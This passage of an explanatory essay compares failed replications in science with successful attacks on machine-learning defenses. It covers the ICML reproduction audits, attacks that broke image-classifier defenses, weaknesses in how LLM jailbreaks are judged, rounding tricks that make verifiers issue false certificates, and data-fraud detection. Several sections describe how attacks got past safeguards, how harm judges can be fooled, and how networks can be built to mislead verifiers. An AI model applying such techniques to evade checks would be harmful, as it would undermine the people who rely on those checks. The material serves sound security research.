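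Old programs also stop working as libraries change. Four of the ICML papers depended on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so no one can now reproduce the papers' results, even if they were correct when published.

Some re-runs fail, or succeed, at a scale too small to be informative. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for contestants' agents, Hugging Face tells the agents to label reduced experiments as "toy" and not to present them as full reproductions. It allows them to substitute a similar open model when the original model is not the paper's contribution. One log in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, by JIghomena, concerns a paper that proposes a way of running language models on long texts. JIghomena instead gave a commercial chatbot ten mathematics problems, twice each, and reported 30 percent accuracy. No result from that test would have counted for or against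 the paper.

SAI reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the claims in the median paper. That median rose to between 42 and 50 percent when SAI left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or exceeded its hardware. These obstacles therefore explain a good part of the poor result, but at least half of the claims in a typical paper still did not reproduce when the experiments ran.

A real contradiction is a result that conflicts with what the authors claimed. SAI's clearest example is a paper whose main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters. The released model had 6.31 percent of its parameters trained, about eight times as many. Abid's list of confirmed problems includes a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler added to make texts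 equal in length). In another case, short experiments missed counterexamples that appeared only later. Several authors accepted the findings and began corrections.

Some contradictions are less serious than others. One contestant's *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false. The contestant ran no models and instead recalculated the paper's own figures. The paper reported a 45 percent drop in performance, while the contestant got about 35 percent. If the recalculation is right, the authors should correct the number, but performance still dropped.

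The audits do not give a reliable rate of real contradictions, though Hugging Face's 23 percent comes closest. That figure is too high to the extent that it includes contested claims and verdicts that reviewers later overturned, and too low because missing code and small-scale tests left many other claims undecided.

### Rates without verdicts

Attack studies used small or hand-picked samples, so they cannot give even an approximate failure rate for the whole field. The Open Science Collaboration's 36 percent, by contrast, has a margin of about ten points either way, and SCORE's 49 percent has a margin of about five. AuditOwl found that eight of 100 papers had complete code, which gives a range of roughly 4 to 15 percent. The replication projects also published every completed attempt, whereas researchers who fail to break a defense usually publish nothing.

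The margins account only for chance in sampling. They assume that the completed studies resemble the many that dropped out. SCORE's coordinators had 1,500 eligible papers, started work on 198 and finished 164. The cancer project completed 26 percent of its planned experiments. Cheap studies were more likely to be completed, and Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why expensive research would replicate better, worse or equally well. The ICML audit covered every oral paper, but it could run experiments only for those with code, and oral papers are not typical of a conference.

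These designs can estimate how many papers in a field would fail, but they seldom settle whether a particular paper is wrong. Tyner and colleagues state that a single failed replication does not justify that conclusion, because the replication may have missed a real effect by chance, contained an error of its own, or differed from the original in a way nobody thought important. They ask how a team today should repeat a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as its example. The team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. Each choice assumes a theory of why the original result occurred, and an original author who holds a different theory can reasonably reject the replication.

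Tramèr and colleagues faced fewer objections of this kind in 2020, when twelve of the thirteen defense teams agreed that the attacks on their work had succeeded. The machine learning audits fall between these two cases. An author whose released model has eight times the stated share of trained parameters has little room to object, but for each of the 242 papers with conflicting logs, the authors can point to a log that supports them.

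People can guess somewhat better than chance which individual studies will fail to replicate. In SCORE, about half the studies replicated, and two groups of forecasters were right 76 and 78 percent of the time, though none of three automated methods was consistently reliable. Authors can still reject a forecast, because it is not a finding about their study. Tyner and colleagues write that whether any given study replicates "does not matter much in the long run", because evidence on a question accumulates from many studies. That is reasonable for a theory of human behavior, but an engineer deciding whether to install a particular defense needs to know whether that defense works.

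## Why a working attack settles more than a failed replication

An engineer can sometimes prove that a particular defense fails, but usually can't prove that it works. A defense is supposed to ensure that no allowed change to an image makes the model answer wrongly, so one such change refutes the claim for that image. Anyone can check this without trusting the attacker or understanding the attack. Defense papers report the percentage of images for which the claim holds, so an attacker has to find such changes for many images. If a paper reports 50 percent robust accuracy on 10,000 images, and an attacker finds altered versions of 6,000 of them that fool the model, the true figure is at most 40 percent.

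Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same imbalance in computer security generally. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. A successful attack can therefore disprove the claim that a precaution is sufficient, but nothing can disprove the claim that it is necessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it.

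### What a failed replication can be blamed on

Nobody can test a scientific hypothesis entirely on its own, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, apply it to replication. Let *T* be a theory, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ the auxiliary assumptions that connect it to an experiment, and *O* the result it predicts. Then

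$$(T\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)\Rightarrow O,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg O\Rightarrow \neg T\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n.$$

If a predicted result does not appear, either the theory or at least one assumption is false, but the researcher cannot deduce which from that result alone. The original authors can therefore blame a failed replication on an error or a changed condition.

Such explanations are sometimes correct. In the 1960s, psychologists found that people's attitudes failed to predict their behavior, which threatened a central idea of the field. Earp and Trafimow say that researchers had measured attitudes poorly, and that strong correlations became the norm once they measured attitudes better.

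An attack also depends on auxiliary assumptions. The attacker must have run the right model, kept the changes within the limit and used the correct labels. But other people can check each of these directly, often within minutes, whereas a psychologist can't list all the conditions that might influence an effect.

Departing from the original method also weakens a failed replication, but not a successful attack. Psychologists distinguish direct replications, which copy the original study as closely as possible, from conceptual ones, which test the same idea in a different way. If a conceptual replication fails, the original researchers can blame the new method. An attacker can replace the original evaluation entirely and still refute the claim that a defense is robust, because that claim covered every allowed change to the input, however it is found.

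### The difference in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks a published psychological effect has a 50 percent chance of being real. A second team repeats the study with 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect an effect of the published size 80 percent of the time. If there is no effect, the replication still comes out significant 5 percent of the time and fails the other 95 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the effect is real after a failed replication is

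$$\frac{0.5\times0.20}{0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.95}\approx 0.17.$$

If the second team's study has 50 percent power, it would miss a real effect half the time, and a failed replication leaves a 34 percent chance that the effect is real.

Even these figures overstate what the failure shows if the effect is real but smaller than published. A study with 80 percent power to detect the published effect has only about 29 percent power to detect an effect half that size. A reader who began with even odds between a half-sized effect and no effect would still give the half-sized effect a 43 percent chance after the failure.

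Now suppose the reader gives a defense a 50 percent chance of being sound, meaning about as robust as its paper reports. An attacker would wrongly report a break of a sound defense 1 percent of the time and would break every unsound one. After a reported break, the chance that the defense is sound is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.5\times0.01+0.5\times1}\approx 0.01.$$

If the attacker can break only 60 percent of unsound defenses, the figure is still under 2 percent.

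Strong believers need many failed replications to change their minds. Earp and Trafimow imagine an admirer who considers an effect 50 times as likely to be real as not. Each failed replication multiplies these odds by a factor that depends on its quality. A first failure with a factor of 0.5, about right for a study with 50 percent power, cuts them to 25 to 1. After ten failures, with factors between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1, so the admirer slightly doubts the effect. If someone believed just as firmly that a defense was sound, a single reported break by the attacker who catches 60 percent of unsound defenses would cut the odds from 50 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1.

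### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a defense, because it depends on the doubtful assumption that the attack was good. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* makes a similar point about psychology, where a wrong theory's prediction can still come true because an auxiliary assumption is also false.

Given how often attackers have succeeded, a reader might start by giving a new defense a 10 percent chance of being sound. If a competent attacker, who breaks 60 percent of unsound defenses, tries and fails, the chance rises to

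$$\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times0.4}\approx 0.22.$$

For simplicity, this ignores false reports of breaks. More failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defense is sound, but how much stronger depends on whether the attackers all overlook the same weaknesses. The middle column of the table assumes that each attacker has an independent 60 percent chance of breaking any unsound defense. The right column assumes that a fifth of unsound defenses resist every known attack and that each attacker has a 75 percent chance of breaking any of the others, so the average is still 60 percent.

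| Attackers who have failed | Chance the defense is sound, independent attackers | Chance the defense is sound, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 41% | 31% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 5 | 92% | 36% |

If the attacks share blind spots, no number of failed attacks can raise the chance that a defense is sound above 36 percent. The real case is probably somewhere between the columns, but nobody can measure where without knowing which of the surviving defenses are unsound.

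### Claims that fail without an attack

Some robustness claims are obviously impossible. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper accepted that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The accepted paper reported over 60 percent accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5.

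MNIST pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white, so an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same solid gray picture. No model, even one that answers at random, can then do better on average than always guessing 1, the most common digit in the test set. That guess is right a little over 11 percent of the time.

The argument doesn't depend on the model or the method, so it applies to every defense. It directly refutes only the accuracy reported at a limit of 0.5, and high robust accuracy is possible at 0.3, the usual limit on MNIST. But the impossible accuracy at 0.5 shows that the paper's attack missed changes that certainly exist, so the attack's results at smaller limits can't be trusted either.

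The same paper reported 83 percent accuracy on some images when nobody was attacking and 94 percent under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. According to Carlini, the researchers replied that their defense removes noise from images and so improves accuracy. He answered that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

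A year earlier, the same conference had accepted AI-Guardian, a defense whose published results had similar flaws. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) notes that the AI-Guardian paper reported attack success of at most 30 percent even with changes of 2.0 per pixel. A change of 1.0 is enough to turn any picture into any other. The AI-Guardian paper also reported that attackers who could replace the central 90 percent of an image succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. Carlini's 2023 paper calls this extremely unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle classify digits by their margins. His 2024 post overstates the point by calling it impossible.

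In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST under straight-line (Euclidean) distance. They report that the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can plausibly claim to withstand larger changes.

### A defense revised after each break

The dispute over the 2024 paper on Sabre, an adversarial defense, shows how a claim can persist after several successful attacks. Carlini found that the evaluation code used a stand-in gradient for a step whose real gradient would have made the attack stronger. Changing one line to remove the stand-in cut the model's accuracy under attack to zero.

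Carlini told the developers, who replied that their released code was incomplete and sent a new version. It included a component that rounds pixel values, which the paper had not mentioned. The developers said the omission was acceptable because the component was not fundamental to their method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini objected that if the component was unnecessary, the defense was insecure without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

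The new version made the opposite mistake by omitting a stand-in gradient from the evaluation, which rounding does need. Adding one changed a single line and brought accuracy below the baseline's. The developers replied that this fix was also incomplete and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times over six weeks asking for a description or code, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. Neither worked, and he published his account on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference.

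Later that month the developers sent a third version, with about 300 lines of changes that the paper did not describe. Carlini disabled one line of code during the attack, and accuracy again fell to zero.

This account comes from Carlini, who paraphrases the developers' replies. Readers can check the attacks without relying on him, because his post prints the first two code changes. The developers may have been right that the first release was a poorly prepared copy of the code they had tested, as research code often is. That would excuse the first break but not the graph in the published paper, which was impossible whichever version produced it.

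Earp and Trafimow describe similar revisions in psychology, where a researcher can always adjust a background assumption after a failed test. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that with enough imagination any theory could survive refutation permanently. In the Sabre dispute, though, each revision was a program that someone could run and break, so the developers could replace a broken version but couldn't make the evidence against it ambiguous.

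Strictly, breaking one version of a defense doesn't show whether the next is sound. Readers have good reason to trust the next one less, because the developers twice believed an evaluation that a one-line change overturned. But an outsider has to test each new version before anyone knows whether it is sound, and the developers can release another more easily than the outsider can finish testing the last.

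### Partial and mistaken breaks

Revising a defense after it is broken isn't always a sign of bad practice. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini attacked a defense that trains a hidden weakness into a model as a trap. Attacks tend to find the trap, and a detector recognizes the images that result. The developers gave him early access to their code. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, where guessing scores 0.5.

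Carlini's first attempt, a standard attack that the developers had also tried, reduced the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. He could not explain why the same attack had failed for them. An improved version, which alternated between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, reduced the AUC to 0.02. The whole effort took two and a half hours.

The developers added randomness and more layers to the detector before their paper appeared. Carlini did not test the amended version and called its robustness an open question. His result therefore completely refutes the baseline defense but not the published one, although a list of broken defenses might include both.

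Disputes about the threat model can leave a similar gap. AI-Guardian covers part of each image with a secret pattern, which makes the model give deliberately scrambled labels, and then unscrambles them. Its developers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the pattern. But their threat model let attackers send images to the defended model and see its scores, which was enough. Carlini changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. For MNIST this takes 785 queries. He then worked out the scrambling from the public model and the pattern from the defended model's scores. The defense's robustness fell from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent, and its developers acknowledged the break.

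If the developers had ruled out queries, the argument would have turned to whether a public service can realistically refuse them.

Sometimes a break is wrong. Stochastic Activation Pruning, the 2018 conference defense that switches off random parts of a network, also averages its answers over many runs. When Carlini rebuilt it for the study with Athalye and Wagner, he left out the averaging. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the attack Athalye and colleagues used does not work on the correct version, whose accuracy stays at the published level. Even after 10,000 steps, the attack made the model give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen less than half the time.

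Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on the network without the defense fooled the defended network 70 percent of the time, more often than the direct attack did. They therefore used the undefended network's gradient while running the real defense, and accuracy fell to 0.1 percent. Dhillon had led the development of the defense, and Carlini says in a footnote that he alone made the original error.

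One of the seven breaks in the best-known study of its kind was invalid for more than two years, although its conclusion turned out to be right. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere was also invalid, because it exceeded the permitted change, and its conclusion also turned out to be right. Both defenses were unsound, but the mistakes suggest that 1 percent may be too low an estimate of how often a sound defense is wrongly reported broken. If the rate is 5 percent and an attacker breaks 60 percent of unsound defenses, a reported break still reduces the chance that a defense is sound from 50 percent to about 8 percent. That is stronger evidence than a failed replication with 80 percent power.

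Dhillon and Carlini say they could find the mistake only because both papers had released their code. Another warning sign was that the faulty copy needed one setting at twice the original paper's recommended value to reach the published accuracy on ordinary images.

### When success needs a judge

It is easy to see whether an attack has made a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, but harder to define success when the aim is to make a chatbot produce something harmful. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that research on language models has lost much of the clarity that work on images had, even though the image work progressed slowly.

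Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge can err in either direction. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. An attack may also fool the judge along with the chatbot, so that the judge marks a harmful answer as harmless. A defense that filters answers with the same model that later acts as the judge gets a perfect score, because the filter has already blocked every answer the judge would mark as harmful. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge also find it hard to tell whether, for instance, bomb-making instructions would work.

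An unreliable judge takes away much of the advantage an attacker has over someone repeating a psychology experiment. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly labels 5 percent of its answers as harmful. An attacker who tries 100 prompts then has a 99 percent chance of at least one apparent success. If the judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance is still 63 percent. More attempts make the evidence weaker, as in p-hacking. A competent person who reads the flagged answers can remove most of this error, but the result then depends on that person's judgment.

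Threat models are vaguer for chatbots than for image classifiers. Attackers on image classifiers have a numerical limit on how much they can change an image, while researchers usually let attackers on chatbots type anything. Rando and colleagues point out that some rule is still necessary, because asking a chatbot to repeat harmful text that the user supplied reveals no real weakness. Companies also update their models without notice, so if an attack that worked in March fails in May, an outsider can't tell whether the original report was mistaken or the company has fixed the problem.

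Rando and colleagues also report some opposing views. Preventing a behavior in every context may be a simpler goal than classifying every image correctly, and messier problems may mean that the field now studies real threats instead of toy ones. They agree that demonstrating attacks on vaguely defined targets is useful when the harm is obvious, but they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions for scientific progress. Some claims about language models can already be checked clearly. For example, if a defense is meant to stop an AI agent from sending a private file to a stranger, researchers can check a log to see whether the agent sent it.

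### What a proof adds

A certified defense avoids the weakness of failed attacks by proving that no allowed change can succeed on a given image. The method that researchers have applied most widely to large images is randomized smoothing. It makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the size of change this protects against as

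$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the top answer, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius *r* is 0.64 in ordinary distance between images. Spreading a change of that size evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each one by about 3/255.

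The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a shift of length *d* lowers the top answer's share from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ). In the example, the 90 percent share falls to 50 percent when *d* reaches 0.64, so no smaller shift can change the majority answer. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so masked gradients are irrelevant.

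The shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so a certificate can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that these methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent. It describes even that rate as too high for security-critical uses, and notes that each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs. A certificate is still far better evidence than a failed attack. Suppose an image has a 10 percent chance of being safe from all changes up to a given size, and the method certifies half of the safe images. If the rate of false certificates is 0.1 percent, a certificate raises the chance to 98 percent, whereas a failed attack raised a similar figure to 22 percent.

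Another limit, which Carlini and colleagues stress, is that a proof covers only specific images, and users usually care about others. The method can certify a new image when it arrives, but this requires all those extra runs. They also wrote in 2019 that the best unproven defenses often appeared far more robust than anything that could be certified.

Certificates also have a Duhem-Quine problem, because each proof relies on assumptions about the program that runs the model. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common single-precision format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1.

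In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this matters. He studied certificates based on a bound *L* on how fast a model's outputs can change. If the top class leads every other class by more than *L* times the permitted change to the input, no permitted change can close the gap. For example, a lead of 3.0 with *L* = 8 is enough for a change of 0.3, since 8 × 0.3 is 2.4. The program that issued the certificates did its own calculations exactly, and its developers had formally verified it.

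Murray still found pairs of images that contradicted the certificates, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the size of change the models were meant to withstand, he found no false certificate for any test image.

He then played an attacker who supplies the model. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST model and subtracted its effect in the next step. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. On a real computer, the large numbers leave less precision for the small ones that decide the answer, and rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The altered model was 98.33 percent accurate, against 98.40 percent before. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 model altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. These are minimum counts,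 because his search could have missed others.

A computer can get different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order may depend on the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these differences and change their behavior on particular machines. Every verification program they tested approved networks that broke the guarantee when deployed. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed networks do not run in exact arithmetic.

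In these demonstrations, someone built the network to mislead the verifier. This is a serious concern for anyone who buys a certified model from a supplier they don't trust, and a minor one for people who train their own. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a company that exploits rounding to produce fake certificates on a known test set, and offers a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also presents such attacks and a remedy, though its authors knew of no certified system in use at the time.

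*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims, even proven ones, improve through counterexamples, much as Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Murray responded to his own counterexamples in this way, keeping the original proof and adding a bound on how far rounding can move a model's outputs for any permitted change to the input. The revised method rejects every certificate he had refuted, still takes milliseconds per image, and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss.

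## Hostile and cooperative checking in other sciences

Researchers in other fields try to refute claims in different ways. Data sleuths examine other people's published data, images or statistics for error or fraud without being invited. Scientists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. Cryptographers publish their ciphers and ask everyone to attack them.

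### Averages that cannot exist

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe a check that needs only a published average and the number of people behind it. In their invented example, 28 students rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, and the paper reports an average of 5.19. Every rating is a whole number, so the total must be one too. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers could have produced 5.19. In general, an average *m* of whole numbers from *N* people, rounded to two decimal places, is possible only if some whole number *S* satisfies

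$$(m-0.005)\,N\ \le\ S\ <\ (m+0.005)\,N.$$

For the flying pigs, *S* would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46. This range is *N*/100 wide, so with 28 people the test catches about 72 percent of wrong averages, and with 100 or more it catches practically none.

Brown and Heathers checked 260 recent articles in three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had averages they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data behind the 21 more serious cases. Nine teams shared theirs, and all nine articles contained reporting errors. The causes were mostly mundane. One team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, and others had misreported the number of participants. Brown and Heathers had misread one of the nine articles, mistaking an average of several questions for a single rating, but that article also had other errors.

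That misreading is easy to make. If each of the 28 students had answered three questions about pigs, the paper's average would cover 84 ratings. A total of 436 would then give the 5.19 that looked impossible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a similar published dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic had treated the attractiveness scores as single ratings, but the experimenters replied that each score combined two or three. Some of the "impossible" averages were possible once this was taken into account. The commentary also warns against using the test on ages, which researchers may record in fractions of a year.

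Like Carlini's argument about solid gray digits, GRIM refutes a published number by arithmetic, without repeating the study, but unlike his argument it depends on correctly understanding how the authors computed their result.

### Improbable trials and repeated pictures

Other sleuths look for results that are possible but very unlikely. In a randomized medical trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and other traits before treatment begins. If they differ far too much or far too little, something may have gone wrong. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, calculates how unlikely the reported differences are. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), he applied this method to 5,087 trials from anaesthetic and general medical journals. Retraction Watch (2017), a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reported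 that the method had identified 98 trials and that journals had already retracted 16 of them.

Screening thousands of trials will turn up some odd ones by chance. If an honest trial reports ten unrelated traits, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that its groups will be more alike on every trait than they would be in half of all honest trials. That result looks damning in a single trial, but about five of 5,087 honest trials would show it. Real traits such as height and weight are related, which makes such results more common. A screener therefore needs a much stricter threshold, and even then an anomaly may have an innocent cause.

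One of the flagged trials was PREDIMED, a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. Its investigators reviewed their records and found that they had assigned some participants to diets by household or, at one site, by clinic, instead of individually. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a corrected version, which reached a similar conclusion in more cautious terms. Carlisle's method had detected a real fault in the trial, though not fraud.

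As an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle had access to much more data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, and he judged that 44 percent of these contained false data, compared with 2 percent of the trials for which he had only summary tables. The journal did not choose the 153 at random, so part of the gap reflects which authors it asked for data. But fabricated rows often repeat in ways that an average conceals, and an outsider with only the published table would miss most of them. The judgments were Carlisle's alone, and he did not try to establish who was responsible for the false data.

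Images are easier for outsiders to check, because the evidence is on the page. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang published *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. Bik had searched 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye for pictures, such as photographs of protein bands, that appeared more than once as if they came from different experiments. Casadevall and Fang then checked her findings, and all three agreed on problems in 3.8 percent of the papers. Some were plain repeats, which could result from inserting the wrong file by mistake. In others, someone had shifted, rotated or altered the copy, which is much harder to do by accident. They thought at least half of the problem papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

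A duplicated image is a little like an adversarial example, since any reader can confirm it in seconds, but it proves less. Even if one picture cannot be what its caption claims, the experiment may have taken place and the conclusion may be correct.

### Data Colada and Francesca Gino

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, whose paper *False-Positive Psychology* measured the effect of flexible analysis, also write a blog called Data Colada. In 2021 they and anonymous junior researchers examined studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor known for research on dishonesty. They sent the school an 18-page report on four of the studies. In June 2023, when they learned that Harvard had asked journals to act on all four papers, they began to publish their evidence.

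The first post, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023), examines an experiment in which 101 people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for money. The paper claimed that signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom cut the share who exaggerated from 79 to 37 percent. The posted spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, except for eight rows that were duplicated or out of order. Those eight rows alone showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

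Excel files store the order in which the program calculates formulas, and this order doesn't change when someone moves a row. The bloggers used it to work out where six of the rows had been. Participant 7, for instance, was among the people who signed at the bottom, but the stored order put that row between participants 3 and 10 of the group that signed nothing, where number 7 belonged. They concluded that someone had moved rows by hand from one group to another, though they could not explain why one of the six had moved only within its own group. They also wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analyzing the data for this experiment.

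The bloggers could later test their suspicions about another of the four studies. In 2020 Gino and two co-authors had reported how morally impure 599 people felt after reading about a networking event. Too few people in one group had given the lowest rating on all seven questions, and too many had answered all 2s or all 3s. The bloggers suspected that someone had raised ratings in this group and lowered them in another. Harvard's investigators had the original survey data, which the bloggers lacked, and a court made the investigators' report public in 2024. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compared the two versions of the data and found that the ratings of 104 people differed. In the first group, 58 people had gone from all 1s to all 2s and 18 from all 1s to all 3s. In the other, 16 high ratings had become very low ones.

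Gino has denied all allegations of misconduct. She suggested that an assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the data, or that the posted file was genuine and someone with access to her survey account had altered the data in the account. Simmons answers that participants also described their feelings in words, which match the survey data but not the posted file. One participant wrote "dirty", but the posted file records that person as feeling not at all dirty. Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he wrote this, but he published the data and code, and his argument about the words doesn't depend on trusting him.

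Gino had sued Harvard, the school's dean and the three bloggers for $25 million in August 2023. In September 2024, Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers and the defamation claims against Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He reasoned that Gino was a public figure and had not shown malice. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2024) explains that a public figure has to prove that a critic knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, while anyone else has to prove only negligence. A sleuth who writes about a little-known researcher therefore has less protection. The bloggers also had to pay for their own defense, because the judge ruled in 2025 that Gino did not have to (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*).

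Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 and then countersued her, alleging that she had given it a falsified dataset to rebut the charges. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert, who found that someone had copied this file onto her work laptop from a USB drive in September 2023 and backdated it to 2010. In a sworn statement, Gino said that the file was genuine and that she had found it among materials from her old office. She denied that she or anyone acting for her had created a backdated file.

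On November 2, 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, cancelling a trial due in December. Flaherty (2026), in *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*, quotes his finding that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had acted dishonestly or without a reasonable basis. Joun stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). A week later the bloggers published *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), on a 2011 paper about leadership in which teams folded T-shirts. They compared Gino's data file with an earlier one from a research assistant and found that the T-shirt counts differed for 29 of 159 people, which they present as evidence of fraud.

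In late November Gino asked Joun to reconsider his ruling on a breach-of-contract claim. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she argued he had applied the wrong standard, and that Harvard's rules require clear and convincing evidence of misconduct. Harvard's countersuit and its request for penalties over allegedly destroyed evidence are still pending.

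The spreadsheet evidence is strong, and Harvard's investigation, which had far better access to the data, agreed with the bloggers. However, the evidence in the first post was about rows in a file. To connect it to the person the lawsuit was about, Harvard needed laptops, email and survey accounts that no blogger could have obtained.

### Rivals who design a test together

Adversarial collaboration is meant to remove the hostility while keeping the disagreement. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman set out rules for it in 2001, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described an outspoken woman named Linda and asked people which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Hertwig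 thought some people misunderstood the word "and", and that the error would disappear if the question asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. Kahneman expected the error to persist.

Mellers acted as arbiter. Under their rules, the two sides agree on an experiment and tell the arbiter beforehand what they expect and how they would interpret an unwelcome result, so that neither can misremember this later. The arbiter controls the data and may publish even if one side withdraws. Both sides accept in advance that the first experiment will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another. In their experiments, the error appeared with some wordings and not with others, and Hertwig and Kahneman each wrote his own interpretation.

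In 2025 *Nature* published a much larger example, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by the Cogitate Consortium. Under workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a tightly connected region at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories designed the experiments with neutral researchers, and they registered their predictions and what each outcome would mean before the results came in.

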